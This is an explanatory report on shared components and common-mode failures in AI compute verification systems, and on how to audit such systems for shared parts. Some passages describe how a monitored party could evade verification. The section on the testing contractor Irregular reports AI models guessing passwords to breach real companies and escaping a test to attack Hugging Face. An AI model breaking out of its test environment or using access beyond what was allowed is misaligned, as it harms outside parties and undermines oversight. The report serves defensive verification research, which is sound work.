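4. The Prover stores the full data. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes, and the Prover sends the matching data to a secure facility that re-runs the work.

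The Verifier doesn't have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of finding at least one.

Unusually, the device contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side supplies some of the parts and uses passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without running software, to watch what the other side's parts send. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

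Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted processors because a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single method can give enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip.

The two sides' parts would still use the same hash function, so a serious mathematical weakness in it would affect both. Cankaya and colleagues use SHA-256 in their storage estimate and suggest a version of SHA-3 for the hardware.

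They also recommend FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture, because an attacker at the factory can't know the circuit in advance. Virtex-7 and Kintex UltraScale+, the two models in their performance and cost estimate, come from Xilinx, which AMD now owns. If each side bought one, both sides would probably depend on the same company's design software.

The biggest potential dependency is outside the device. Cankaya and colleagues leave the re-running facility out of their design, but refer to a proposal that relies on secure enclaves and attestation. If the facility used the Intel or AMD enclaves that TEE.fail broke, the Verifier would rely on a jointly trusted processor to check evidence, even though the design avoids one when collecting it. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest running the work on untrusted hardware surrounded by taps, or simulating the hardware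 in software.

Re-running work exactly also creates a reason to share software. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same job because of rounding, and a Prover could hide information in those differences. For a cluster of 200,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. One remedy is to re-run the job with the same hardware, kernels and settings, so that any difference is suspicious. But a faulty kernel would then give the same wrong answer both times, and comparing the results would not reveal the fault.

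The device was still a concept when Cankaya and colleagues published their 2026 paper, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would work only if inspectors could rule out every other way of sending data from the building.

### Designs and parts compared

This table lists the requirements that Baker, Ansari, Cankaya and their co-authors state. It also lists parts that the designs would probably need, marked "inferred".

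| Design | Processor | Operating system | Cryptography | Compiler | AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation | AI chips and main processors with secure boot | Vetted system software | Signing key in the chip; signing library (inferred) | Secure compiler for the Verifier's software | Code that recognises models in memory (inferred) |
| Network taps | In one version, a guarantee processor based on OpenTitan or Caliptra; jointly secured chips for analysis | Small system in the tap (inferred) | Keys for encrypted traffic; signing library (inferred) | In one approach, a compiler both sides trust | Knowledge of the kernels a framework produces (inferred) |
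| Analog sensors with re-execution | Trusted cluster, perhaps with the Prover's type of AI chip | System for the cluster (inferred) | Signing library for readings (inferred) | Compiler for the re-run code (inferred) | The Prover's framework or a compatible one (inferred) |
| Gateway device | Separate processors for each side, probably FPGAs | Perhaps none on an FPGA; one on any server that handles packets (inferred) | SHA-256 or SHA-3; method for agreeing random numbers | FPGA design software (inferred) | None in the device (inferred); the same kernels for an exact replay |
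| Whistleblowers and interviews | None essential (inferred) | None essential (inferred) | Perhaps secure messaging (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |

Two designs with similar entries won't necessarily contain the same product. A tap and a power meter could both need a signing library but use different ones. However, the papers don't name a library for either device, so the devices' makers could independently choose the same popular one, as many competing vendors did with OpenSSL.

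The Verifier might also use AI to examine the evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could eventually act as auditors, partly because the Verifier could erase their memory of confidential data afterwards. If the same AI model examined the evidence from every technical layer, a trick that fooled it in one layer might work in all of them.

### Shared solutions to shared security problems

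In Appendix A.1, Baker and colleagues look at how to secure everything a technical check relies on, from the Verifier's software down to the physical chip. At each level, they want the maker to disclose the design, and experts to confirm that the device matches it, test it for flaws and fix any they find. Many mechanisms face the same problems, so those problems "may be amenable to shared solutions".

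Sharing components between verification layers could save a lot of inspection work. Suppose on-chip attestation, taps and sensors each need an operating system, a hypervisor (which keeps several operating systems separate on one machine), firmware and a root of trust. Experts would have to inspect 12 parts if each layer had its own, but only four if the layers shared them. Each of those four could then be a risk group of one, meaning that its failure alone could bring down all three layers. More careful inspection would make a flaw less likely but wouldn't reduce the number of layers it affects.

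One possible shared part is KVM, an open-source hypervisor. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that a small hypervisor like KVM could be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. They say such hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. However, KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a device using it would normally contain much more code than KVM itself.

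States could also share inspection methods. To check a chip, experts can remove its layers one at a time and photograph each under a powerful microscope. If that method can't reveal a certain kind of tampering, experts will miss it in the chips of every verification layer. Sharing a flawed inspection method is less dangerous than sharing a flawed component, because someone would still have to tamper with each kind of chip.

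Some of the appendix's solutions would make one layer rely directly on another. For instance, the Verifier may need to know that an AI chip always ran approved firmware, not just during inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters could help confirm this. A Prover that could falsify the meter readings might then defeat the sensors and hide a change to the chip's firmware, even if the meter and the chip shared no parts.

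### What whistleblowers and interviews share

A whistleblower can report a secret training run in a private conversation, without any of the hardware in the table, and interviews also need little technology. Whistleblowing and interviews would therefore still be useful if a software flaw disabled the taps, sensors and on-chip records together.

They would also make such a flaw harder to exploit. A Prover might need people to find the flaw, tamper with equipment and run the forbidden job, and any of them could tell the Verifier. But one engineer could discover a flaw by accident and tell only a few colleagues, which would leave the Verifier with few potential sources.

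The main thing these two layers would share is their workforce. To estimate how many people might know something, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies had publicly listed for several models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken both layers at once.

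Baker and colleagues also want the Verifier to have a secure computer system for tracking its findings. If the Verifier put interview notes and sensor results into the same system, it would create a shared dependency, because someone who broke in could read or alter both.

National intelligence work is less separate from the technology because it can include hacking. Baker and colleagues point out that better security for AI systems might make it harder to use hacking for verification. A very secure hypervisor could therefore strengthen on-chip attestation but leave the Verifier's spies with less information.

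### Copied code in AI inference engines

Shared code has already caused security problems in AI software. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described nearly identical flaws in several inference engines, the programs that run trained models and return their answers.

The engines received Python objects through ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and rebuilt them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it loads. The connections didn't check who sent the data, so an attacker who could reach one might be able to take control of the server.

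Oligo Security found the pattern in software from several organisations:

| Software | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | The project made a safer engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA added a check on incoming messages in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Modular replaced pickle in June 2025 |
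| SGLang | Its fixes were incomplete when Oligo Security published its findings |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | It was still vulnerable when Oligo Security published its findings |

The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Max Server had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's software. Oligo Security found the flaw there first, but its account doesn't show that every project copied from Meta. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently, since pickle and ZeroMQ made it easy.

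A software bill of materials (SBOM) could have listed ZeroMQ in each product, but it probably would have left out the unsafe lines, as with other copied code. ZeroMQ was working as intended, so updating it wouldn't necessarily have helped.

SGLang's list of users includes xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and China's Tsinghua University. A Prover and a Verifier could easily choose the same inference engine. A trusted cluster might need to run the Prover's engine to repeat a job exactly. If the cluster also loaded the Prover's files through unsafe code, the Prover could try to attack the computers checking it.

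Oligo Security sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But the companies' own fixes support its main finding, and the "Adapted from vLLM" comment is direct evidence of copying.

### Compilers and testing frameworks

AI chips from competing companies can also depend on the same compiler project. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all use LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts, in the compilers for their graphics processors. A bug in a part that all three use could affect code for all three brands. Each company also adds a lot of its own code, and a bug there might affect only its own chips.

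This matters if the Verifier converts a Prover's job to run on another company's chips. The two results would come from different hardware, but not necessarily from independent compilers. An auditor would need to compare the LLVM versions and each company's changes.

Tests of AI models can also depend on the same software. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free framework for running and scoring such tests, and other evaluators use it, including the American organisation METR. A scoring bug in Inspect could give two evaluators the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like particularly strong evidence if they had used different tests.

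### Four AI companies and one testing contractor

A shared dependency can also be a service provider. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during security tests. All four had used Irregular, an Israeli contractor that builds imitation company networks for AI models to attack.

The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, Google had asked it to get information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password for the real company's service. In the other two, it found login details in public online files. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's model also hacked a real outside service.

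One misconfiguration probably explains both companies' cases, although the evidence is stronger for Google:

- **Irregular's account:** On 18 September, it confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular had traced its customers' disclosures to one test scenario.
- **The companies' accounts:** Google blamed a bug in the test environment that let the model reach the internet, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Constantin reports that OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured environment.
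- **A detail in common:** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a case in which a fictional company's name matched a real one. This fits Irregular's claim about a single scenario.
- **Meta's account:** StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular and was investigating. This adds little independent support.

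Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more specifically on 3 November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

Irregular has an obvious reason to prefer to blame one mistake. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like a single incident. His criticism is fair as a point about how many organisations the models attacked, but it doesn't refute Irregular's explanation, because several attacks can have the same cause.

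Reports also differ on the dates, with Constantin placing all the incidents in May and TechRadar placing Meta's and Anthropic's in July. If TechRadar is right, the misconfiguration may have lasted for months or happened more than once. Irregular is still the main source for the claim of a single cause.

It also doesn't explain every breach that year. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SC Media warns against treating the incident as the same kind of failure.

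Constantin argues that the breaches were largely one problem at one supplier, and says that news reports treated them for months as separate escapes by different companies' models. A Verifier could make the same mistake if a single contractor tested models from several states. The models' SBOMs wouldn't show the connection, because a contractor isn't a component of the model.

This dependency could be hard to avoid. StartupCafe describes Irregular, a company with about 35 employees, as one of the few that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models.

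## One closely inspected part or several separate ones

Suppose an audit finds that a network tap and a power meter sign their readings with the same library. The parties could keep the library and pay experts to examine it thoroughly, or they could require one manufacturer to use a different library. Engineers disagree about which is safer. The safer choice depends on how much the inspection would find and how different the separate parts really are.

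### The case for sharing

Few people can find subtle flaws in cryptographic code or chip designs. If ten companies each design their own root of trust, these experts have to divide their time among ten designs, and some will get very little.

Caliptra's founders made this argument when they released version 0.5. In the announcement from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, Partha Ranganathan of Google says that open development lets companies "collectively harden a robust IP block that all of us can trust". Mark Russinovich of Microsoft says low-level hardware security needs more transparency and consistency. These launch-day statements explain the founders' reasoning, but the 26 vulnerabilities that NCC Group found in an early version are better evidence for it.

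Rival states have another reason to share a design, since neither will trust one it can't read. FlexHEG is a proposal to put a guarantee processor and an AI chip in a tamper-proof case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the devices would have to be fully open source and auditable for all parties to trust them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that commercial security chips are a poor substitute because their makers rush to beat competitors and buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is. They prefer open, non-profit projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and the operating system seL4. These projects have little money, but governments could easily give them more.

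seL4 shows what a concentrated effort can achieve. Its developers published a mathematical proof in 2009 that its code does what its specification says. Baker and colleagues note that such proofs take a lot of labour and are hard to produce for complex software, so it makes sense to pay for one proof and share the result.

Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic gave a small demonstration of how several parties could inspect the same code and then run it on private data from multiple organisations. Everyone can check the code down to the last byte, which isn't possible with a human inspector. But such demonstrations rely on hardware that can compute in secret, such as secure enclaves, and TEE.fail showed that reading the code is not enough if the enclave is weak.

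Reading a design may not reveal a deliberate weakness either. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rivals could design a part together from scratch and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness.

Inspectors would also have to check the finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every thousand devices. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. This helps detect tampering in the factory, but it would not reveal a design mistake, because every chip would match the faulty design. Baker and colleagues add that the Verifier must confirm that an open root of trust controls the chip's security and isn't a decoy.

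### The case for separate parts

A flaw that inspectors miss in a shared library can disable every layer that uses the library. If the tap and the meter use different libraries, such a flaw disables only one of them.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a co-author of the gateway proposal, goes further and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states can both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a chip without adding circuits, by changing how the factory treated the silicon. The change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify*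 makes a similar point about the United States and Russia, and adds that each side felt safe enough trusting its own chips.

Cankaya's working paper proposes at least three small computer clusters inside the Prover's data centre. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters have different hardware, software and supply chains. Each receives the same evidence and re-runs the same work, and no result leaves unless they all agree.

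Requiring agreement, as Cankaya's rule does, is safer than taking a vote. In a vote, two clusters with the same flaw could outvote the one that got the right answer. When the clusters must agree, one sound cluster is enough to stop a false result.

Aarne and Petrie describe a smaller version for a single device. Each of two rival blocs would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, provided the blocs didn't collude. Aarne and Petrie expect the added security overhead to be tolerable, and give the example of a rise from 5% to 10%.

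Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, but only for the Verifier's own equipment, where the Verifier chooses the suppliers. This would not make the Prover's AI chips trustworthy.

Separate parts have costs that their supporters sometimes underrate:

- **More false stops:** If each of three clusters has a harmless fault in 1% of checks, about 3% of checks will end in disagreement. Someone then has to work out whether the cause was a bug or cheating.
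- **A new way to leak secrets:** A dishonest cluster could disagree on purpose, and Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can reveal one bit of information. He suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults.
- **Some sharing remains:** Aarne and Petrie's two processors would still need a case that both blocs trust, to protect the mechanism that compares their outputs. One option is to put one bloc's case inside the other's.
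- **A common specification:** Both processors would follow the same text, so both teams could make the same mistake, as many teams did with the Fiat–Shamir step.

Real diversity is also hard to build. Cankaya cites a research system called SAFER PATH, whose security depends on having physically different processors, but its prototype had 30 identical cores on one chip. Verde, another project he cites, gets exactly matching results from AI models on different kinds of processor, but they were all made by NVIDIA. Comparing results across different companies' chips may be harder.

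### How much better a shared part must be

Suppose two separate versions of a part each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of each version's failures have a common cause (a beta factor of 0.1).

1. The common cause makes both fail 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time.
2. Each version also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time. Both do so together 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time.
3. The total is about 0.11%.

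A single shared part would have to fail no more than 0.11% of the time to match them, which makes it about nine times more reliable than either version. In general, if each version fails with probability p, both fail with probability of roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p still at 1%, the answer changes a lot with beta:

| Beta factor | Both versions fail | How many times more reliable a shared part must be |
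|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 2 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 |

When beta is about 0.1 or higher, a single version must be roughly 1/β times more reliable to match a pair, so a second, closely related version adds little. In 2014, LibreSSL still contained 75% of the inherited OpenSSL flaws that Blessing and colleagues checked. If beta were also 0.75 for OpenSSL and LibreSSL used as a pair, a single library would need to be only about 1.3 times more reliable to match them. Flaw counts are only a rough guide to failures, but this one shows why an auditor should check whether versions come from the same code family before recommending a second one.

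Whether inspection can make a shared part nine times better depends on how much expert time is available. Suppose a new part has a 16% chance of containing a flaw that the Prover can exploit, and each month of inspection halves that chance. Beta is again 0.1.

With four months of expert time, two separate parts are safer than one shared part. The shared part gets all four months, which leaves a 1% chance that the Prover can defeat it. The separate parts get two months each, which leaves a 4% chance for each part and about a 0.53% chance that the Prover can defeat both. With eight months, the shared part is safer. The Prover's chance of defeating it falls to about 0.06%, compared with 1% for each separate part and 0.11% for both.

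This comparison also depends on beta. If beta were 0.3 in the four-month case, the Prover would have about a 1.3% chance of defeating both separate parts, which is worse than the 1% chance for the shared part.

The example favors sharing one part because it assumes that each month of inspection is as productive as the last. Infineon's chips and library went through about 80 evaluations without anyone reporting the EUCLEAK flaw. The flaw was found with a new method, and more months of the same tests would probably have made little difference.

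### Studies of diverse software

Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, survey decades of attempts to use different programs for the same job. The results mostly favour diversity:

- **Databases and web servers:** Two studies found that competing products had very few failures in common. Other researchers then ran three different web servers on three different operating systems and sent them a month of requests to a university website, about 800,000 in all. An attack that works on one server should make its response differ from the others', so a mismatch can serve as an alarm. The system raised few false alarms.
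- **Operating systems:** A 2014 study by Garcia and colleagues compared the security flaws recorded for different systems and concluded that mixing them does help a service survive intrusions.
- **Antivirus programs:** Running several programs together detected 98% of 7,220 pieces of malicious software. The combination did better than a single program in 35% of cases.

These studies are useful because they involve real products, but they don't supply a beta factor for AI verification. The operating-system study used the US National Vulnerability Database, which Blessing and colleagues later found badly incomplete for OpenSSL's forks. The study could therefore have missed flaws that two systems shared. All of the studies date from 2014 or earlier, before Heartbleed and Log4Shell had shown how many competing products contain the same library. The antivirus programs together still missed 2%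 of the samples, or about 144, and a Prover would look for the equivalent of those missed samples.

Simulations by Chen and colleagues showed that diversity doesn't always improve security. When it did help, diversity in several layers of software, such as the applications, libraries and operating system, worked better than diversity in only one. However, one of the two most effective defences in the simulations was to reduce the number of flaws or keep attackers from getting the means to exploit them, which supports spending on inspection. The other was tight control over which programs can communicate, which would help whether or not the parts are shared.

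Ethereum, a blockchain network, could provide larger-scale evidence. Its operators can choose among several separately written programs, called clients, though these appear to share some cryptographic libraries. A bug in one client's own code should affect only the operators who chose that client, but a bug in a shared library could affect several clients at once. An auditor would need to know which clients use which library before treating the number of clients as a measure of safety.

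### What AI systems found in common libraries

AI systems now inspect software too, and they have already found flaws that people missed for decades. OpenSSL's developers fixed 12 flaws on 27 January 2026. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the security company AISLE, which says its AI system found all 12. *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that some dated back to 1998.

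AISLE sells this service and has an incentive to publicise its successes, but OpenSSL's records support at least part of the claim. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of the January flaws to two AISLE researchers and someone from another organisation. If that person found it separately, two teams found the same flaw at about the same time, and a hostile state might have found it too.

The flaws from 1998 are evidence against relying too heavily on inspection. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received money, full-time developers and a code audit, but the flaws were still there twelve years later. They are also a reason for caution about forks, because LibreSSL and BoringSSL copied OpenSSL in 2014 and would have inherited any of these flaws in the code they kept.

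In April, OpenSSL's developers fixed seven more flaws, and AISLE reports that it found five of them. Tencent, which is Chinese, and Anthropic, which is American, had also reported flaws, so companies from rival states were searching the same library. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL accepted AISLE's repairs for half of the flaws AISLE had found.

Other libraries and products had similar problems. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers more than 1,000 open-source projects, which by the model's estimate contained 6,202 serious flaws. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic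 has a commercial interest in these figures, though the outside reviews make them more credible.

One of those flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. wolfSSL is separate from OpenSSL, so a Verifier might choose it for a second device. But Kovacs (2026), in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, reports that each library's developers released fixes for about a dozen flaws in late September, including serious ones. An attacker who had searched both libraries earlier in the year might have found a way into both devices, even if the libraries shared no flaw.

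### Faster repair and faster attack

The Verifier and a hostile state can both use AI to search for flaws. Sharing a part across layers helps if the Verifier finds a flaw first, because one repair protects every layer. But a hostile state that finds the flaw first can exploit it in every layer until someone else notices.

Finding flaws has recently become faster than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had repaired 75 of them. It expected more repairs soon, since many of the reports were recent. But some developers had asked it to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Anthropic also knew of another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. A state with a comparable model could compile a similar list and keep it secret.

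Some developers are much faster. wolfSSL says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average. Users then have to install the fix, which might take far longer on a device in the Prover's data centre because both parties would want to inspect the new software first. During that time, the published fix could show the Prover where the flaw is.

A case from October 2026 shows how little time there may be to repair a flaw once it is found. An OpenAI model had helped researchers find a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls this one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reports that details leaked online and attempted attacks surged while researchers raced to repair the flaw.

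According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the PHP flaws could have affected up to 70% of websites. The underlying bug was two years old and had stumped human developers, but researchers using AI turned it into working attacks within two weeks. Inspectors may therefore need to reconsider bugs they once judged harmless, such as the two-byte error in the TPM reference code, which Microsoft rated as low-risk for its cloud.

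Using separate parts helps less as flaws become easier to find. Suppose a hostile state has a 10% chance of knowing of an unrepaired flaw in any given part. It could defeat a shared part 10% of the time but both of two fully independent parts only 1% of the time, so separation makes it ten times less likely to succeed. If AI raises the 10% to 50%, the state could defeat the shared part half the time and both separate parts a quarter of the time, so separation only halves its chances. If the Verifier's searches and repairs instead lower the 10% to 1%, separation makes the state a hundred times less likely to succeed.

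Separate parts are safer in all three cases, but the example assumes that they are independent and that each gets as much attention as the shared part would. AI makes the second assumption more plausible, because an AI system can search two libraries for flaws with much less human effort. Repairs still take human time, so two libraries could mean twice as many reports for the same few developers.

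AI searches for flaws are most valuable before a chip goes into production, when a flaw in an open design costs little to fix. Once the design is in millions of AI chips, a hostile state can keep searching it for years with better and better models, and the chips' owner may be unable to repair the flaws it finds. This makes a shared circuit riskier than a shared software library of the same quality, because developers can update the library.

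### Sharing some parts and separating others

Aarne and Petrie think the parties can use different approaches for different parts of the system. Experts can check the logic of a processor and its software after someone else has designed them, so an existing open design may be good enough. Tamper-proof cases are harder to check this way, and Aarne and Petrie suggest rivals may need to design new ones together.

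They also describe a swap in which each bloc builds the cases for the other's AI chips, giving each a reason to build cases that the other can't open. They would not extend the swap to guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the ones it built that let it disable its rival's chips.

Cankaya suggests keeping the separate parts very small. Each side would have a simple trusted computer that compares results and a fast AI chip that does the heavy calculation. The simple computer would give the AI chip the inputs of a declared job but not the Prover's claimed result, so a tampered chip couldn't copy the expected answer. Both sides could therefore use ordinary AI chips without fully trusting them.

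This makes a shared AI chip less dangerous, although a design flaw common to both sides' chips could still produce matching errors.

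## How to audit an AI verification system for shared parts

Before two states decide which parts to share and which to keep separate, they need to know what their verification layers already have in common. A search in late 2026 found no published audit that checked an AI verification system for shared parts. The closest work covers AI agents and their auditors rather than treaty hardware. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit on whom the auditor answers to, what technology the auditor runs on and what evidence the auditor has. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that auditors should measure independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from an organisation chart.

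An auditor could still assemble a procedure from existing methods for software, cloud services and chips, although nobody appears to have tried them together:

1. Set the boundary of the system.
2. Collect a component list for every device.
3. Check the lists against the installed software and a sample of chips.
4. Group related components into code families.
5. Add standards and design choices.
6. Build a fault graph.
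7. Rank the risk groups.
8. Replace, isolate or accept each shared part.
9. Repeat the audit after every update.

### Setting the boundary

The auditor should include everything that could change a layer's results, even if it never enters the data centre. That covers the compilers and chip design software behind each device, the source of its clock time, the cluster that analyses its readings and the contractors who test it. An audit limited to the code of the AI models would have missed Irregular's part in the security incidents at four AI companies.

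Update keys are a shared part that is easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's designer usually has the authority to sign new firmware for it. If one company can sign updates for both a network tap and a power meter, it can change both, however different their code is. The auditor should record who holds each key and whether anyone else can revoke it.

The audit boundary should also include AI coding tools and any AI model that inspectors use to read firmware. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions but license the same AI model, which gives their software the same blind spots. It cites two 2026 preprints in which researchers repeated a well-known experiment on separately written programs, with AI coding agents writing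 the programs, and found substantial common-mode failure.

### Collecting the component lists

An invented system with three layers can show how the steps work. Layer A signs records on the AI chips, layer B taps the network, and layer C re-runs samples of the declared work. Their makers supply these lists:

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux | Linux | Linux |
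| Cryptographic library | OpenSSL | OpenSSL | BoringSSL |
| Other software | libspdm, which handles attestation between devices | A packet library, which reads network traffic | PyTorch, an AI framework, and a GPU compiler |
| Hardware | A root-of-trust block and a CPU enclave | An Arm core | None listed |

Real lists would have hundreds of entries. An auditor should immediately return a list like C's, which includes no processor, to its maker. To keep the example small, suppose the three layers have separate tools, update keys and contractors.

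Only Linux is on all three lists. A and C share one of their eight distinct entries, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/8, or about 0.13. An auditor who stopped here would conclude that A and C were nearly independent apart from the operating system.

### Checking the lists against the installed software

A component list is only the maker's claim, and even honest makers' tools miss some components. The auditor should therefore choose a working device at random and copy the software from its memory, instead of accepting a copy from the maker.

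If the maker's builds are reproducible, the auditor can rebuild the software from the declared source and check whether the result exactly matches the maker's binary. If they aren't, the auditor has to search the binary itself, which can reveal a second copy of a library inside another component.

A firmware fingerprint reported by the device itself isn't enough for an audit. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware could hide its malicious properties from such a check. They suggest physically scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally just the part with the first start-up code.

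A device with many entries that inspectors couldn't check shouldn't count as independent of anything.

### Delayering and scanning sampled chips

Chips are much harder to check. Technicians remove a chip's package, then photograph the chip layer by layer with a scanning electron microscope. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes taking up to 1,000 images and stitching them together. Software then identifies the gates, the small circuits that do basic logic, and traces the wires between them. The result is a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and connections.

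This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that a high-quality image of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer, though the ratio may have changed since then.

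Inspectors can save time by using more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest removing a different number of layers from each of several identical chips, then scanning them all at once. They cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips, so one complete set of images could use up 100 chips. Inspectors would need repeat images to remove noise, and taking three of each layer would bring the total to 300. Scanning only the security module would reduce the area to photograph, but inspectors could then miss an undeclared circuit elsewhere on the chip.

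### Matching a chip to its declared design

If the maker discloses the design file, inspectors can compare images of the chip with it gate by gate. The best public evidence on how well this works comes from four chips that Puschner and colleagues altered and photographed for a 2023 trial. Their manufacturing processes were labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres; smaller numbers mean finer features. In the original trial, every missed change was on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

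*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same images with a better method. It combined 50 examples of each gate type into a reference pattern, which reduced the effect of dust and blur. It then checked whether each gate on the chip fitted its declared type better than any other.

The method found every altered gate on all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms on three of them but more on the 65-nanometre chip, because the software mistook bright spots in that chip's images for parts of the circuit. It needs images from only one side of the chip, so inspectors don't have to remove every layer, which is slow.

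A perfect score on four chips is encouraging, but whoever altered them had not picked the changes hardest to see. For each manufacturing process, Dorschel and colleagues then simulated swaps within each of the ten most similar pairs of gate types. At 65 nanometres, their method missed about half the swaps for two pairs and about 20% or fewer for each of the other eight. Some gates with different functions look the same in these images, so a swap between them could go unnoticed.

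Designers can avoid most of this problem by leaving such gates out. When Dorschel and colleagues did so for a 28-nanometre processor, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. States could write this rule into the specification for a tap or a meter with almost no effect on the chip's area or power use.

Dorschel and colleagues assume the declared design is trustworthy, which is the main limitation of their work for an audit of shared parts. Image matching can show that a factory made the chip in the design file, but a root-of-trust block that the designer copied from another company would still match that file. The auditor has to search the design itself for reused blocks.

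Inspectors could also repeat the steps that turn the original circuit description into a layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different layout each time, and that a single modern chip design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

### Finding reused blocks in a netlist

If the maker won't disclose the design, the auditor can look for reused blocks in the netlist recovered from the chip. Karadağ and colleagues describe how researchers approach this:

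1. They divide the netlist into groups of closely connected gates, because parts of one block usually have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip.
2. They compare each group with a library of known blocks. Some methods compare the pattern of connections, and others compare what the circuits do.
3. They can use formal verification to confirm that a suspected match really behaves like the known block.

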